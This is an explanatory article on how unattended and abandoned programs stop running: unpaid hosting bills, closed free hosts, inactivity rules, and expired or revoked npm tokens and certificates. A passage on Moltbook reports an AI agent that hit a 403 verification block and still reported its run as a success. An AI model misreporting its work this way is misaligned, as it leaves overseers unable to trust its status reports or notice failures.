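# How abandoned automation usually stops: unpaid bills, changed interfaces and expired credentials

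## What an unattended program depends on

An unattended program is a script, bot, cloud workload or AI agent that runs with no person watching or maintaining it. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act over many steps. Unattended programs typically do routine jobs, such as copying files every night or posting the weather to a social network. An abandoned program is permanently unattended because its owner has died, left or lost interest, or was a company that no longer exists.

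A program doesn't stop just because its owner abandons it. A nightly script on a rented server keeps running after its author dies. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a design-fiction paper, starts from the fact that AI agents operating through a blockchain likewise keep running when their owner dies or loses the seed phrase, the list of words that restores access to a cryptocurrency wallet. But the paper also describes the usual arrangement behind these agents, in which a human puts money in the wallet and supplies the computing. Without the owner, no one is there to pay the next bill, read the next warning email or rewrite the script when a service changes, so the program runs only until it needs one of those things done.

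Most abandoned automation may stop because of a lapsed account or a changed interface rather than a fault in the program, but that depends partly on how the failures are classified.

### Environmental decay and the other endings

Environmental decay is the failure of things a program relies on while its own code stays the same. Programmers often call it software rot. Hinsen (2017), in *Sustainable software and reproducible research*, objected to that name because it implies that code disintegrates with time, when the change is actually in what the code relies on. He preferred "software collapse", comparing it to an earthquake bringing down a house.

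Hinsen divided the software used in scientific computing into four layers. From the bottom up, they are operating systems and compilers, general scientific libraries, the tools of a particular discipline, and scripts written for a single project. A change in any layer can break the software above it. The project scripts are the most exposed, since almost nobody maintains them once the project is over. Hinsen knew of no proven technique for making a program robust against such changes, though he noted that banks have kept software in the old language COBOL running for decades. A scientist can in principle keep a script working by keeping an old computer with its old libraries, but this wouldn't work for a bot that relies on Google's map service, because nobody outside Google can keep an old copy of the service.

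A bug, by contrast, is a fault in the program's own code. A fair test for telling a bug from decay is whether the program would have stopped even if nothing else had changed. For example, a script with a bug might write to a log file without limit until the disk is full.

Owners also shut bots down deliberately. Matt Waite, a journalism professor who taught a class on bots, listed reasons for doing this in OpenNews' *Die, Bot, Die!*: the news story behind the bot has moved on, the audience has lost interest, or the bot has started to embarrass its owner. His own example was a bot that posted scrambled versions of his old tweets, some of them aimed at lawyers he respected. He could have stopped it by deleting one line from a file, but he instead added a filter to keep it from naming other people and let it run.

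Finally, a program can stop because a service removes it for breaking rules, as when a social network deletes an account for sending spam. The network's interface still works for everyone else.

Real cases can fit more than one of these headings. In *Simple Stock Bot End-of-Life*, Biggs described closing a chat bot that had reported share prices for more than five years and had grown to about 15,000 monthly users. The chat service Discord had refused the bot permission to read users' messages, which it needed to spot ticker symbols. Market data had once cost Biggs $30 to $50 a month, but returning to the bot's long-time supplier would now have cost $2,700. Biggs ended the bot on purpose, so it would count as a deliberate shutdown if classified by who turned it off, but as environmental decay if classified by cause. Classifying by cause is more useful here, because the refusal and the prices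 would very likely have crippled the bot even if Biggs had abandoned it.

Rule-breaking can be similarly hard to classify. When a platform changes its rules, a bot that complied the day before can violate them without any change to its code, which is closer to decay than to misconduct.

### The parts, and who controls them

The program needs a scheduler to start it at set times. On Linux machines the usual one is cron, which reads a table of jobs and the times to run them. Waite's bot was one line in such a table. The program also needs a host, the machine that runs the code. Waite used a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, which had been running in his office for nearly 120 days when he wrote. An owner with that set-up controls both the scheduler and the host, and depends on others only for electricity and a network connection.

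Many owners rely on another company to run their programs on a schedule. GitHub, which stores code and can also run it, disables scheduled jobs in a public repository (a project's shared folder of code) after 60 days without activity there. This limit is based on changes to the project, so GitHub can disable a useful script that works perfectly and never needs editing.

A program that people or other machines need to find usually has a domain name, such as example.org. The owner registers the name for a fixed term through a company called a registrar, and loses it if nobody renews it. A program requests data or actions from other programs through an interface called an API. The API's provider decides what it offers, who can use it and what it costs.

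Most APIs require a credential, which is proof of the right to use them. A token is a string that a service issues to a program in place of a password, and the service can cancel it. A certificate is a dated file, signed by an outside body called a certificate authority, that proves a server's identity to those who connect to it. Both commonly expire. The program also depends on a payment method, usually a card, which the bank controls. The card expires too, and a provider may then suspend the account.

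Of these seven parts, then, an owner can keep the scheduler and the host at home. The rest belong to someone else.

### The shark bot

Mark Sample made the Twitter bot @shark_girls in 2015. It posted in the voices of Mary Lee and Katharine, two real great white sharks that carried tracking devices. The program assembled Mary Lee's poetry from the work of the poet H.D. and Katharine's travel journal from Virginia Woolf's novel *Night and Day*. Each post gave where and when the shark had surfaced.

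Sample later listed what had to go right for a post to appear. The trackers had to work, and a shark had to stay at the surface for more than 90 seconds so that satellites could fix its position. The bot then took that position from a server belonging to OCEARCH, the group that follows the sharks. OCEARCH had never documented this server for outsiders and could have closed it at any time. Google's maps API had to supply a satellite picture of the spot, the program had to produce the text, and Twitter had to accept the bot as an authorised user. Beyond Sample's list, the bot also depended on a host, the posting account and the contact details behind it, and a person to pay for whatever stopped being free.

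| Link | Who controlled it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Trackers and surfacing | OCEARCH, and the sharks | Both sharks went silent |
| Position data | OCEARCH | Old positions stayed available |
| Maps API | Google | Google began to require a billing account |
| Text | Sample | The poetry still worked; the prose ran out |
| Posting account | Twitter | Twitter wanted a phone number for the bot |
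| Host | Sample, or a hosting company | No reported failure |
| Payer | Sample and a card issuer | Google wanted a card; Sample did not supply one |

Only the maps link is clearly documented. Google (2018) announced new terms on 2 May and told developers to set up a billing account and a valid API key by 11 June. A week before that deadline, it gave them another month. The new pricing began on 16 July, according to Google's *Maps* help page. Even free use now required a billing account, and so a card. The charges themselves were probably not the obstacle, because in its announcement Google made the first $200 of use each month free and estimated that most developers would stay under that. A bot that fetched one picture per post would surely have been among them.

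The bot last posted on 20 August 2018, five weeks after the change. That timing fits the maps explanation without proving it. Mary Lee had sent her last signal in June 2017, more than a year earlier. The prose had reached the end of its source text, which is no kind of environmental decay: Sample had written a program with a finite supply of material. And there was the phone number. At the peak Sample had about 50 bots running, and by the time of the list he was moving a single number around among the three or so he still kept up, in fear that Twitter would ban every bot associated with it. (In 2023 Twitter also cut back sharply what programs could do there for free.)

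When four of a program's dependencies have failed, naming any one as the reason it stopped is somewhat arbitrary. This makes causes hard to count, because the first failure hides others that would have stopped the program later, and further failures build up unnoticed once it is no longer running.

Changes outside the bot had broken it, but nearly all of the damage was fixable. Open alternatives to Google's maps existed, the old shark positions would have been good enough, and Sample judged that a few hours' work could have mostly restored the bot. It stayed broken because he decided that his care was better spent elsewhere.

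### How the risks add up

Suppose every link has a known expiry date. The program then ends at the earliest one:

life = min(T1, T2, …, Tn)

If an API version closes in month 9, the domain name lapses in month 12 and the card expires in month 30, the program stops in month 9. Paying for ten years of the domain name in advance would not keep the program running longer.

Many links have no date. A company may change its terms this year or in five years, and for these the useful quantity is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that something still running stops. If a link's hazard rate is a constant h, the chance that it still works at time t is exp(−ht). NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the engineering statistics handbook from the US standards agency, gives the rule for a system that stops at its first failure: if the parts fail independently, multiply their chances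 of survival and add their hazard rates. For a program with hazards h1, h2 and so on, the chance of surviving to time t is therefore

S(t) = exp(−h1t) × exp(−h2t) × … = exp(−(h1 + h2 + …)t)

The median life is the time by which half of such programs have stopped. Setting S(t) to one half and solving for t gives

median life = 0.693 / (h1 + h2 + …)

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.

For a bot like Sample's, illustrative annual hazards might be 0.4 for the payer, 0.3 each for the posting account and the data source, 0.2 each for the maps API and the host, and 0.1 for the trackers. Nobody has measured these rates. They total 1.5 a year, which gives a median life of about 5.5 months. About 22% of such bots would reach their first anniversary and 5% their second.

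No single link in the example looks alarming. If nothing else could fail, the payer, which is the weakest link, would have a median life of about 21 months, and the trackers nearly seven years. The program's median life is short because it depends on so many links. Perfecting one link therefore helps little. With a payer who never fails, the total failure rate drops to 1.1 per year and the median rises only to about 7.6 months.

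A program can also face both fixed dates and hazards. If the same bot's maps API is set to shut down in month 9, about 32% of such bots will run until the shutdown, and all of those will stop then.

The real @shark_girls lasted about three years, which would have a one-in-ninety chance of happening at these invented rates. The rates may be too high, but the model also leaves out repairs. NIST restricts this calculation to systems that nobody repairs, or to the first failure of systems that somebody does. While Sample was willing to fix the bot, a broken link only interrupted it. Once a bot is abandoned, the first broken link stops it permanently.

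Assuming constant hazards is also a simplification. NIST describes a typical product's failure rate as a bathtub-shaped curve: high at first, flat for most of its life, then rising as parts wear out. The constant-rate formula suits the flat stretch. An abandoned program's risks are probably less evenly spread over time than that, since renewals and withdrawals fall on particular days.

A program's dependencies may not fail independently. One email address often receives the renewal notices and password resets for the host, the domain name and the posting account, so losing it puts all three at risk. An expired or cancelled payment card can likewise put every paid service at risk. Google's 2018 change affected two dependencies at once by requiring both an API key and a billing account.

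Adding the failure rates of a program's dependencies overstates its fragility when they share a cause of failure. Suppose the host, the domain name and the maps API each appear to fail at a rate of 0.3 a year, in every case because the same payment card stops working. Adding the rates gives 0.9 a year and a median life of about nine months. But a single card failure stops all three, so the true rate is 0.3 a year and the median life is about 28 months.

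Backups can make a program more likely to keep running. NIST gives the example of a space probe whose computer has a mean life of 30 months. The probe has a 45% chance of completing a two-year mission, but a spare computer that switches on when the original fails raises this to 81%. A second host could help a bot in the same way if the switch is automatic. But the gain depends on the two hosts failing independently, and if the same card pays for both, its expiry can take both down.

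## Unpaid bills and free hosting that ends

An abandoned program can keep running as long as the hosting company can charge its owner's card each month. A charge may eventually fail, for example because the card has expired or the bank has issued a new one with a different number. Even then, the program may run for weeks while the company retries the card and emails the owner, because hosting companies don't want to lose a customer over an out-of-date card.

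### From a declined charge to a deleted account

*Pay-Go Delinquency Timing*, from the online storage company Wasabi, is one of the clearest published schedules. Wasabi counts the days from an unpaid invoice.

| Days | What Wasabi does | Effect on a program |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Tries the card and emails the customer about each attempt | None |
| 4–30 | Tries again on days 12 and 25, with an email each time | None |
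| 31–60 | Declares the account delinquent and blocks uploads | Saving files fails; reading them still works |
| 61–89 | Makes the account inactive and stops invoicing | Saving and reading both fail |
| 90 onwards | Sends a last warning, then deletes the account | The files are gone |

Suppose a nightly backup job stores its copies with Wasabi, the owner has died, and nobody pays the 1 July invoice. The job runs normally through July while the warnings go to an inbox that nobody opens. Uploads start to fail on 1 August. The old copies stay readable until about the end of August, and Wasabi deletes them around the end of September. A bot that only reads from the same storage, say to post old photographs, would last a month longer than the backup job.

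When AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, suspends an account, the customer has 30 days to reinstate it before AWS closes it. The closure becomes permanent 60 days later, 90 days after suspension, and AWS deletes the content of permanently closed accounts. AWS updated this guidance in 2026. The older terms, which appear in *Account suspension timeline*, a thread on the company's support forum, AWS re:Post, allowed 90 days between closure and termination, or 120 days from suspension. Customers who close an account themselves have 90 days to reopen it, according to AWS.

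According to a reply in the same forum thread, AWS can suspend an account with unpaid bills at any time of the month, but the reply doesn't specify how many days pass before suspension.

Most programs on AWS probably stop being useful when the account is suspended. According to an answer in AWS re:Post's *do aws still charge if your account is suspended*, every API call to an AWS service then fails, and customers can't reach their stored data or running machines. A script that fetches a file from AWS storage would therefore fail at its next run. But according to the same answer, AWS doesn't immediately terminate (destroy) the machines, so a self-contained script that calls no AWS service might conceivably keep running for a while with its owner locked out. Charges also continue to build up, so rescuing the program gets more expensive the longer the suspension goes unnoticed.

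A program can also lose its domain name when its AWS account is closed. After a 30-day wait, AWS deletes the domain names that the account holds through Amazon's own registrar.

Google Cloud describes what happens after a missed payment but doesn't say how many days each step takes. According to its *Resolve Cloud Billing issues*, customers on automatic payments pay on the first of each month and whenever their balance reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of €500, a workload that costs €1,675 a month leads to four charges, so a card that has stopped working is noticed fairly soon. A hobby bot that costs €3 a month leads to only one charge, so a card that stops working on the 2nd can go unnoticed for four weeks. After a declined payment, Google may stop the customer's services until the payment goes through. If the billing account stays invalid for a "protracted period", Google may permanently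 remove some resources.

How long an unattended program runs should be measured to the date it stops working. Deletion often comes months later, and until then someone may still be able to revive the program. Even paying the bill before deletion may not be enough to restart it. Google Cloud warns that customers may have to restart virtual machines by hand after they re-enable billing. If a relative pays the bill without knowing about the machines, the program may well stay down.

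A commenter under AWS's guidance describes starting several AWS services while studying for an AWS exam, having to break off, and forgetting to shut them down. The bill went unpaid and AWS suspended the account. Years later, the commenter couldn't remember the login. AWS's password-reset page showed that no such account existed, but its sign-up page rejected the same email address because it already belonged to an account.

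### What a replaced card does to subscriptions

There is little data on what happens to hosting accounts when a card changes, but very good data on consumer subscriptions. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used transactions from a large US payment card network between August 2017 and December 2021. They started with 69 subscription services, found 57 in the card data and selected ten large ones. Their agreement with the data provider kept them from naming the ten, which include entertainment, security, retail goods and newspapers.

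Their method relies on card replacements, which change what happens when a subscriber does nothing. The subscription normally renews, but after the bank replaces a card, it usually ends unless the subscriber enters the new details. The date a card expires or goes missing has little to do with how much its holder likes a newspaper, so if many more people drop the newspaper around that date than at other times, the replacement is very likely the reason.

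The researchers picked accounts whose card changed exactly once, either 6, 12 or 18 months after the holder signed up for a service, and followed each for 25 months. They left out the first month because many people quit after a one-month trial. This gave them 635,021 pairs of an account and a service. For each service they tracked the retention rate, the share of initial subscribers still paying.

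On average, the services lost 8% of their original subscribers per month around a card replacement, against 2% in other months. The researchers couldn't date replacements exactly, so the loss is spread over two months and totals about 16%, compared with about 4% in two ordinary months. The losses varied widely between services. One, labelled I, lost 15% per month around a replacement and 1% in other months, while two others each lost 5% per month around a replacement and 3% in other months.

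The researchers checked whether people had moved their spending in general to other cards, and most had evidently gone on using the same account. The average number of purchases on an account fell from 44.2 to 36.8 in the replacement month and was back to 42.1 two months later. Purchases of groceries and petrol, which don't involve subscriptions, recovered completely. This leaves a fairly weak case that people had only moved their subscriptions to another card while they waited for the new one, which would look like cancellations in the data.

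Einav and colleagues then built a model of inattention to estimate how long people pay for things they no longer want. Let v be what the service is worth to a subscriber in a given month, minus its price. It drifts from month to month:

v(t) = ρ × v(t−1) + ε(t)

Here ρ sets how much of last month's value carries over, and ε is a random shock. In an ordinary month the subscriber reconsiders the subscription with probability λ, and cancels only if v has fallen below zero. When the card changes, every subscriber reconsiders the subscription. The average estimate of λ across the ten services was 0.18. For service I it was 0.045, so a typical subscriber reconsidered about once in 22 months.

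In this model, inattention raised sellers' revenue by an average of 87%, with a range of 14% to 230%. A second model, in which people pay attention but find cancelling a nuisance, gave an average increase of 120%. The researchers could not distinguish between the two models with their data, though they think inattention probably matters more. In both models, much of the revenue comes from people who would have stopped paying if they had to choose again each month. A forgotten hosting bill could keep being paid in the same way for as long as the card works.

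The study is limited as evidence about abandoned programs. It leaves out business cards and prepaid cards, which probably pay for a good deal of cloud computing. It also can't separate payers who were absent from payers who saw the request for new card details and decided not to renew. The sample probably contains few absent payers, because the researchers required every account to have at least one transaction in each of the 25 months. If someone had died and their only remaining charge was a subscription, the account would have had no transactions after the subscription lapsed, and the researchers would have dropped it.

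Still, the results suggest what the survival curve of abandoned programs might look like. The 2% who leave in an ordinary month are presumably mostly people who decide to cancel. Abandoned programs have nobody to make that decision, so their payments should hold almost steady between card replacements. When a card is replaced, nobody enters the new number, so the loss should be far greater than 16% unless the host gets the number some other way. The curve would be nearly flat between replacements and drop sharply at each one, unlike the smooth curve that a constant hazard rate produces.

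### What keeps an unwatched payment going

When a bank reissues a card, it sends the new number and expiry date to the card network, which passes them on to merchants that have signed up for updates. The charge then goes through as usual.

Einav and colleagues first assumed that every subscriber has to make a choice when a card changes. As a check, they assumed instead that only half do, as might happen if merchants updated many cards automatically. The estimated ratio of revenue with inattention to revenue without it rose from 1.87 to 3.08. They didn't observe how many cards merchants really update this way, which may be the most important unknown for abandoned programs that pay by card.

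A simple calculation shows how much depends on it. Suppose cards last T years, owners abandon their programs at random points in a card's life, and a share u of cards update automatically at expiry. Leave out every other cause of failure. As long as u is no more than one half, the time by which half the payments have lapsed is

median = T / (2 × (1 − u))

If cards last four years and none are updated, the median time until payments stop is two years. It rises to about two years and eight months if a quarter of cards are updated, and to four years if half are. These figures are illustrative. Updating also depends on the merchant, so some hosts may get the new card details at every expiry while others fail at the first. At a host that always gets them, payments could continue for as long as the bank keeps issuing cards.

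A backup payment card works like a spare host. Google Cloud lets customers add one and charges it only if the main card fails. A backup card is less likely to keep a service running for long if both cards belong to the same person at the same bank.

Prepaying replaces an uncertain date with a known one. A balance of $240 keeps a server that costs $5 a month going for four years, whatever happens to the card, provided that the price stays the same and the host doesn't let the balance expire. Promotional credit is less durable: credits from AWS's free tier expire 12 months after the customer opens the account, according to AWS. (An AI agent with its own wallet is in a similar position, except that it might be able to top up the balance.)

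Companies can keep a forgotten workload running longer than individuals can. The charge for one idle server is a line on a large invoice, and the person who approves the invoice may not know what the server does. The company pays because it needs everything else on the bill.

Hosting charges can continue after the payer dies or becomes insolvent. A bank generally closes or freezes a customer's accounts once someone reports the death. Until then the charges go through; after that, the next one fails and the host's grace period begins. When a company becomes insolvent, an administrator or trustee usually takes control of its money and has good reason to cancel services that bring in no income, but only if they can work out what each charge is for. There seem to be no measurements of how long hosting charges continue in either situation. The delay could plausibly be a few weeks for a well-run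 estate and years for an account that the heirs don't know about.

### Free hosts that close

Many bots have no bill because the host gives away small amounts of computing. Free hosting removes the risk that the owner's card will fail, but the bot may not outlast a paid one, because whoever pays for the machine can stop.

Heroku, a hosting company owned by Salesforce, was popular for hobby projects for years. In 2022 it announced that it would end its free plans from 28 November because its staff were spending an "extraordinary amount of effort" on fraud and abuse. The cheapest replacements it quoted cost $7 a month for a dyno (Heroku's name for the container that runs a customer's program) and $9 a month for a Postgres database.

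Heroku also explained what would happen to customers who did nothing, including anyone who had abandoned a program. It would move free dynos to a new paid plan and scale them down to zero, so the programs on them would stop running. Scheduled jobs that used free dynos would fail, and Heroku would delete free databases on personal accounts. On the day itself, Heroku (2022) confirmed that it had begun the conversions and was queuing databases for deletion.

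When Heroku's free hosting ended, a program stopped and its data could be deleted at almost the same time, whereas an AWS customer who falls behind on payments has about three months between the two. An owner who returned to Heroku in spring 2023 could have bought a paid plan and restarted the program, but would probably have found the database gone.

A Reddit bot that dealt with YouTube timestamps was one of the programs that went offline. In *Archiving Youtube Timestamp Reddit Bot*, Sheehan recalls that it had climbed from 350th in a ranking of Reddit bots in November 2021 to 99th in September 2022, two months before the free plans ended. The bot had needed no attention until it lost its free host. Moving it would have taken an afternoon's work, which Sheehan didn't want to do and never did. When Reddit began charging for heavy use of its API in July 2023, the bot could still have run within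 the free allowance, but by then Sheehan had lost interest in both the bot and Reddit. The bot would also have stayed offline if its owner had died or moved on.

A free service can also depend on one person's savings. The server botsin.space hosted accounts for bots on Mastodon, a social network made up of many independently run servers. The bots' code generally ran elsewhere. The server's operator opened it in April 2017 and announced in late 2024 that it would close. According to the announcement, which survives in downes.ca's *RIP botsin.space*, the server had a few thousand active accounts and about 32 million posts. The largest Mastodon server had around 110 million posts from more than two million users, so the bots had posted far more per account.

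Posts on the Mastodon server botsin.space took up storage and bandwidth, and donations never covered the bills. muffinlabs' *botsin.space postmortem* (2024) recounts that monthly costs took a long time to pass $50 and another long time to pass $100. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, the number of active accounts rose from 700 to 1,100 a month and the number of posts from just under one million to three million. A Mastodon software upgrade later slowed the server badly, and the operator saw no real fix except expensive hardware.

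The operator refused offers from several people and organisations to fund the server or take it over. He realised after the announcement how much he wanted to stop. He also worried about giving strangers the private data of bot owners who had chosen to stay anonymous, and at least one offer came from someone he knew to be malicious. On 16 December 2024 he made the server read-only, which blocked all new posts. After that, a bot's script could keep running on its owner's machine and submit a post every hour, but the server would reject it.

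A bot could move to a new server only if someone was looking after it. Mastodon's *Trunk tidbits October 2024* (2024) noted that owners should already have seen a notice on the site and might have received an email, depending on their settings. Bortzmeyer (2025), in *New fediverse instance for my bots*, describes the new home of two bots that answer technical questions about internet routing and domain names. In Kingsborough LibTech's *Thanksgiving challenge, bots edition*, a librarian writes of having five bots on the server and wanting to move three, so even an attentive owner was ready to let two go.

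Paying a host that also serves free users doesn't always keep an automation running. Glitch, a site where people built and ran small web apps, ended hosting for everyone on 8 July 2025, including paying members, whom it refunded for unused time. Glitch cited the cost of running millions of apps, misuse and the arrival of better alternatives. Owners had until 31 December to download their code and set up redirects from their old web addresses to a new site. The shutdown was mostly complete by late July, according to Glitch's *Until we meet again* (2025).

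Some free hosting now has a time limit. New AWS customers can choose a free plan that lasts six months or until their credits run out, whichever comes first. AWS then closes the account and keeps the content for 90 days in case the customer decides to pay. It sends warnings 15, 7 and 2 days before the six months are up. Accounts created before 15 July 2025 remain under an older scheme. An abandoned program on the new free plan can therefore run for at most six months after its owner signed up.

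### Rules against inactivity

A free host can remove programs whose owners have left, even if the host itself stays open for decades. Inactivity rules generally measure what the owner does, so a program that runs constantly can still count as inactive.

On 26 October 2022, a month before its free plans ended, Heroku began to delete accounts whose owners had been inactive for over a year. Heroku's *I have running apps / add-ons* explains that customers with running apps received a warning because they hadn't logged in for 365 days and hadn't used any paid resources for six months. According to Heroku's *What happens if I take no action on my inactive account*, the company left paid apps alone even when the account was inactive.

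The warnings could easily fail to reach someone who would act on them. Heroku sent one copy of *Deletion of your data is pending unless you act now*, a "second and final notice", to a mailing list. It gave the recipient 15 days to log in. Whoever set up the account had apparently used a group's shared address. This can be sensible because several people see the message, but each of them may assume somebody else will deal with it.

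Google waits longer before deleting personal accounts. It may delete an account and its data after two years without use, and the earliest such deletions were due in December 2023. It first emails the account and any recovery address. Its examples of use are things people do while signed in, such as reading email or watching a video, and the policy doesn't make clear whether a nightly script that reads a spreadsheet would count. As at Heroku, a current paid subscription protects the account, and so does a gift card with money left on it. The policy doesn't cover accounts from an employer or a school.

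Losing a Google account could harm even a program that uses no Google services, if the owner used the account's mailbox for renewal notices and password resets.

GitHub's limit is much shorter. It still disables scheduled jobs in public repositories after 60 days without activity there, according to GitHub's *Disabling and enabling a workflow*. One user of roam2github, a tool for backing up notes, described on GitHub how this stopped their backups. The job ran in a public repository, which avoided the limit on free running time, and saved the notes to a private one. Because nothing changed in the public repository, GitHub disabled the job after 60 days, and the user missed the email about it. Another user suggested having the job write a small file, perhaps containing the time of its last run, to its own repository. If GitHub counts that as activity, a job could stay enabled indefinitely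 by saving its results in its own repository, while an equally useful job that saves them elsewhere is disabled after two months.

The person who receives these emails may also have left. According to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, notifications about a scheduled job go to whoever last edited its schedule. If that person leaves the organisation, the job can continue, because GitHub checks only that their account still exists and is in good standing. Some large companies manage their employees' GitHub accounts centrally, and there the job stops once the company withdraws that person's account. At a small firm where people use their own accounts, the job could run for years under the name of someone who has left.

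## Expired and revoked credentials

A program with paid hosting and a working schedule can still fail because a service no longer accepts its credential. Owners usually set up the credential when they first connect the program to the service, then forget about it. The program presents it on every run, so any run can fail.

### How a service checks a token

A person usually has to request the first token. The owner logs in to the service, asks for a token and chooses what it will allow, such as reading data or posting messages. The service generates a long random string and records its account, permissions and expiry date. The owner pastes the string into a settings file or a store of secrets at the hosting company. Each time the program runs, it sends the string with its request. The service looks up the string and carries out the request if the token is still valid, the account is in good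 standing and the token permits the action.

Some services issue a short-lived access token together with a longer-lived refresh token. The access token might work for an hour, after which the program uses the refresh token to get another. This can happen many times a day with nobody present, so how long the program can run depends less on the life of an access token than on whether any renewal needs a person.

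When a web service refuses a request, the program receives an error code. Generally, code 401 means the service doesn't accept the credential, and 403 means it won't allow the action. Depending on how the author wrote the program, it may crash, or it may log the error and try again every night, perhaps for years.

ChatBotKit's *Moltbook Daily Heartbeat & Owner Verification Issue* is the log of an AI agent that met such a refusal on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. On its daily run, the agent fetched its instructions and its key, requested its home page on the network and got a 403 error. It then failed to upvote a post, though it could still read the public feed, which needs no credential. Moltbook required the agent's human owner to complete a verification step on a web page. The agent identified this requirement but still reported the run as a success,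 so an owner who checked only the status would not have seen the problem.

In another run, described in ChatBotKit's *Moltbook Integration and Troubleshooting*, the same agent found one function that still accepted its key. The function would have emailed the owner a set-up link, but the agent didn't have the owner's address.

That agent's key was valid, but the problem was with the account behind it. A service can also lock, suspend or delete an account, as when a company withdraws a departed employee's login or Google deletes an inactive account. A token that belongs to the account then stops working, even if it wasn't due to expire for years.

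Scheduled expiry is easier to predict than mass revocation because the service sets the date when it issues the token. The program fails at its first run after that date. In a mass revocation, a provider cancels a class of tokens at once, often because thieves have stolen some of them. Thousands of unrelated programs can then stop on the same day, so a count of how abandoned programs end would vary greatly depending on whether it included such a day. The programs' logs might not help much in identifying the cause, since an expired token, a revoked token and a deleted account can all produce the same 401 error.

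### The end of npm's permanent tokens

npm is the main public registry of JavaScript packages, which are pieces of code that other programs reuse. GitHub owns it. Suppose a script publishes a new version of a package every night with the latest currency exchange rates. Until late 2025 its owner could create a "classic" npm token, which had no expiry date, store it with the service that ran the script, and never think about it again.

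A token that works unattended for years is also useful to a thief. After attackers compromised several popular packages in 2025, GitHub began to restrict tokens that can publish packages. According to GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025), new publishing tokens would last seven days by default and 90 days at most. Previously, the default was 30 days and there was no maximum. The limits applied to "granular" tokens, a newer type that an owner can restrict to particular packages and actions. GitHub said existing granular tokens would keep their expiry dates.

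A few weeks after giving that assurance, on 5 November 2025, GitHub shortened the life of existing write tokens so that any due to expire after 3 February 2026 would expire on that date (*npm security update*, 2025). If an owner had picked a date in 2030 and then died, this change would have cut the script's remaining access from more than four years to three months.

GitHub revoked all npm classic tokens on 9 December, according to its *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025), and nobody can restore them. It had planned to revoke them on 19 November, so abandoned scripts that used them had another 20 days. A person who logs in to npm by hand now gets a session that lasts two hours.

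The nightly script would stop on a different date depending on what its owner had stored before leaving:

| Stored credential | Last day or date of failure |
|---|---|
| Classic token | Fails on 9 December 2025 |
| Older write token with an expiry date in 2030 | Expires on 3 February 2026 |
| Write token from 9 December 2025, default life | Expires on 16 December 2025 |
| Write token from 9 December 2025, longest life | Expires on 9 March 2026 |
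| Write token from 1 December 2026, longest life | Loses direct publishing around January 2027 |
| None, because the script uses trusted publishing | No expiry date |

The token from December 2026 should be valid until 1 March 2027, but GitHub plans to restrict it before then. An unattended script needs a token that skips two-factor authentication (2FA), a second proof of identity that a person gives when logging in. From about January 2027, such a token will only be able to submit a new version for a maintainer to approve with 2FA, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). An abandoned script could keep submitting exchange rates every night until its token expired, with nobody to approve them.

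Until the summer of 2026, a script could in principle have got round the 90-day limit by replacing its own token before each expiry, because a token that skipped 2FA could create other tokens. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) announced that these tokens would lose this ability, because a thief with one leaked token could also use it to create others and take over the account.

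Revoking the token doesn't remove what the script has already published. Programs that depend on the package can still download the last version, so they may keep using exchange rates that get older every day.

There seems to be no count of the scripts that the revocation stopped. A package maintainer who writes at philna.sh (2026) had a workflow that used a long-lived token to publish each new version of a package. When a package next needed an update, the maintainer had to change the method and found that npm's instructions were incomplete. Someone who publishes infrequently could easily go months without noticing that a token had stopped working.

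### Publishing without a stored token

Trusted publishing replaces the stored token with a check on where the script is running. The owner first tells npm which repository and workflow file (the list of steps that the build service follows) may publish the package. When the script runs, the build service issues it a signed statement of its identity. npm checks who signed the statement, which workflow it names and whether it is addressed to npm, then compares it with the owner's record. If everything matches, npm issues a token for that one package, which the script uses to publish and then discards. Optimism, which develops software for the Ethereum blockchain and moved its own packages to this system, says the token lasts for minutes.

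Other registries use the same exchange, which Larson, of the Python Software Foundation, describes as a general standard. The build service can issue a new statement for every run, so the owner has nothing to replace by a set date.

Trusted publishing makes the script more dependent on the build service. The September 2025 version of npm's guide limited it to machines run by GitHub or GitLab, and GitHub's *npm trusted publishing now supports CircleCI* (2026) announced support for a third company. Owners could not use their own machines, though npm planned to support this later. An owner who had kept the scheduler and the host at home would have had to move both to another company.

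GitHub disables scheduled workflows in public repositories after 60 days without activity, so a nightly script that uses trusted publishing on GitHub's schedule could stop sooner than it would have with a 90-day token and a scheduler at home.

The owner also has to set up trusted publishing before leaving, because npm requires 2FA for the set-up command and doesn't accept a token that bypasses 2FA. npm doesn't check the configuration when the owner saves it, so a misspelt file name produces an "Unable to authenticate" error only when the script first tries to publish. The owner therefore needs to stay for at least one successful run. Until September 2026, npm allowed only one trusted publishing configuration per package, and, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), some maintainers kept a long-lived token for the publishing routes it couldn't cover.

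### How certificates expire

To get a certificate for a website, the owner generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one on the server and sends the public one to a certificate authority. The authority checks that the applicant controls the domain name, often by asking them to put a particular file on the site. It then signs a certificate that ties the name to the public key for a fixed period.

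When a browser or another program connects, the server presents this certificate. The program checks that the name matches, that the current date is within the certificate's validity period and that an authority it trusts signed the certificate. If the certificate has expired, a properly written program disconnects before sending its request. A script then typically reports the expiry, and a browser shows a full-page warning.

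An abandoned website can lose almost all its visitors when its certificate expires, even if its server still works. An abandoned script that only calls other people's services is less exposed to this problem, since those services usually have staff who renew the certificates. But the script's machine keeps its own list of trusted certificate authorities. If nobody updates that list for many years, the machine may reject valid certificates from authorities that have since changed their keys.

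Expired credentials can disrupt large companies too. On 6 December 2018 mobile data failed on O2's network in Britain for most of a day. About 32 million people used the network, including customers of smaller brands that rented capacity on it. In Japan, some 30 million SoftBank customers lost service for about four and a half hours. Ericsson, which supplied network software to both companies, traced the failure mainly to an expired certificate in that software. Engineers restored these networks within hours, but the same failure is permanent on an abandoned server because nobody is there to notice it and install a fix.

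The maximum life of a public web certificate is falling in steps. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, approved the schedule in 2025. Twenty-five authorities voted for it and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted for it.

| Date of issue | Maximum life | Average time left if abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
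| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
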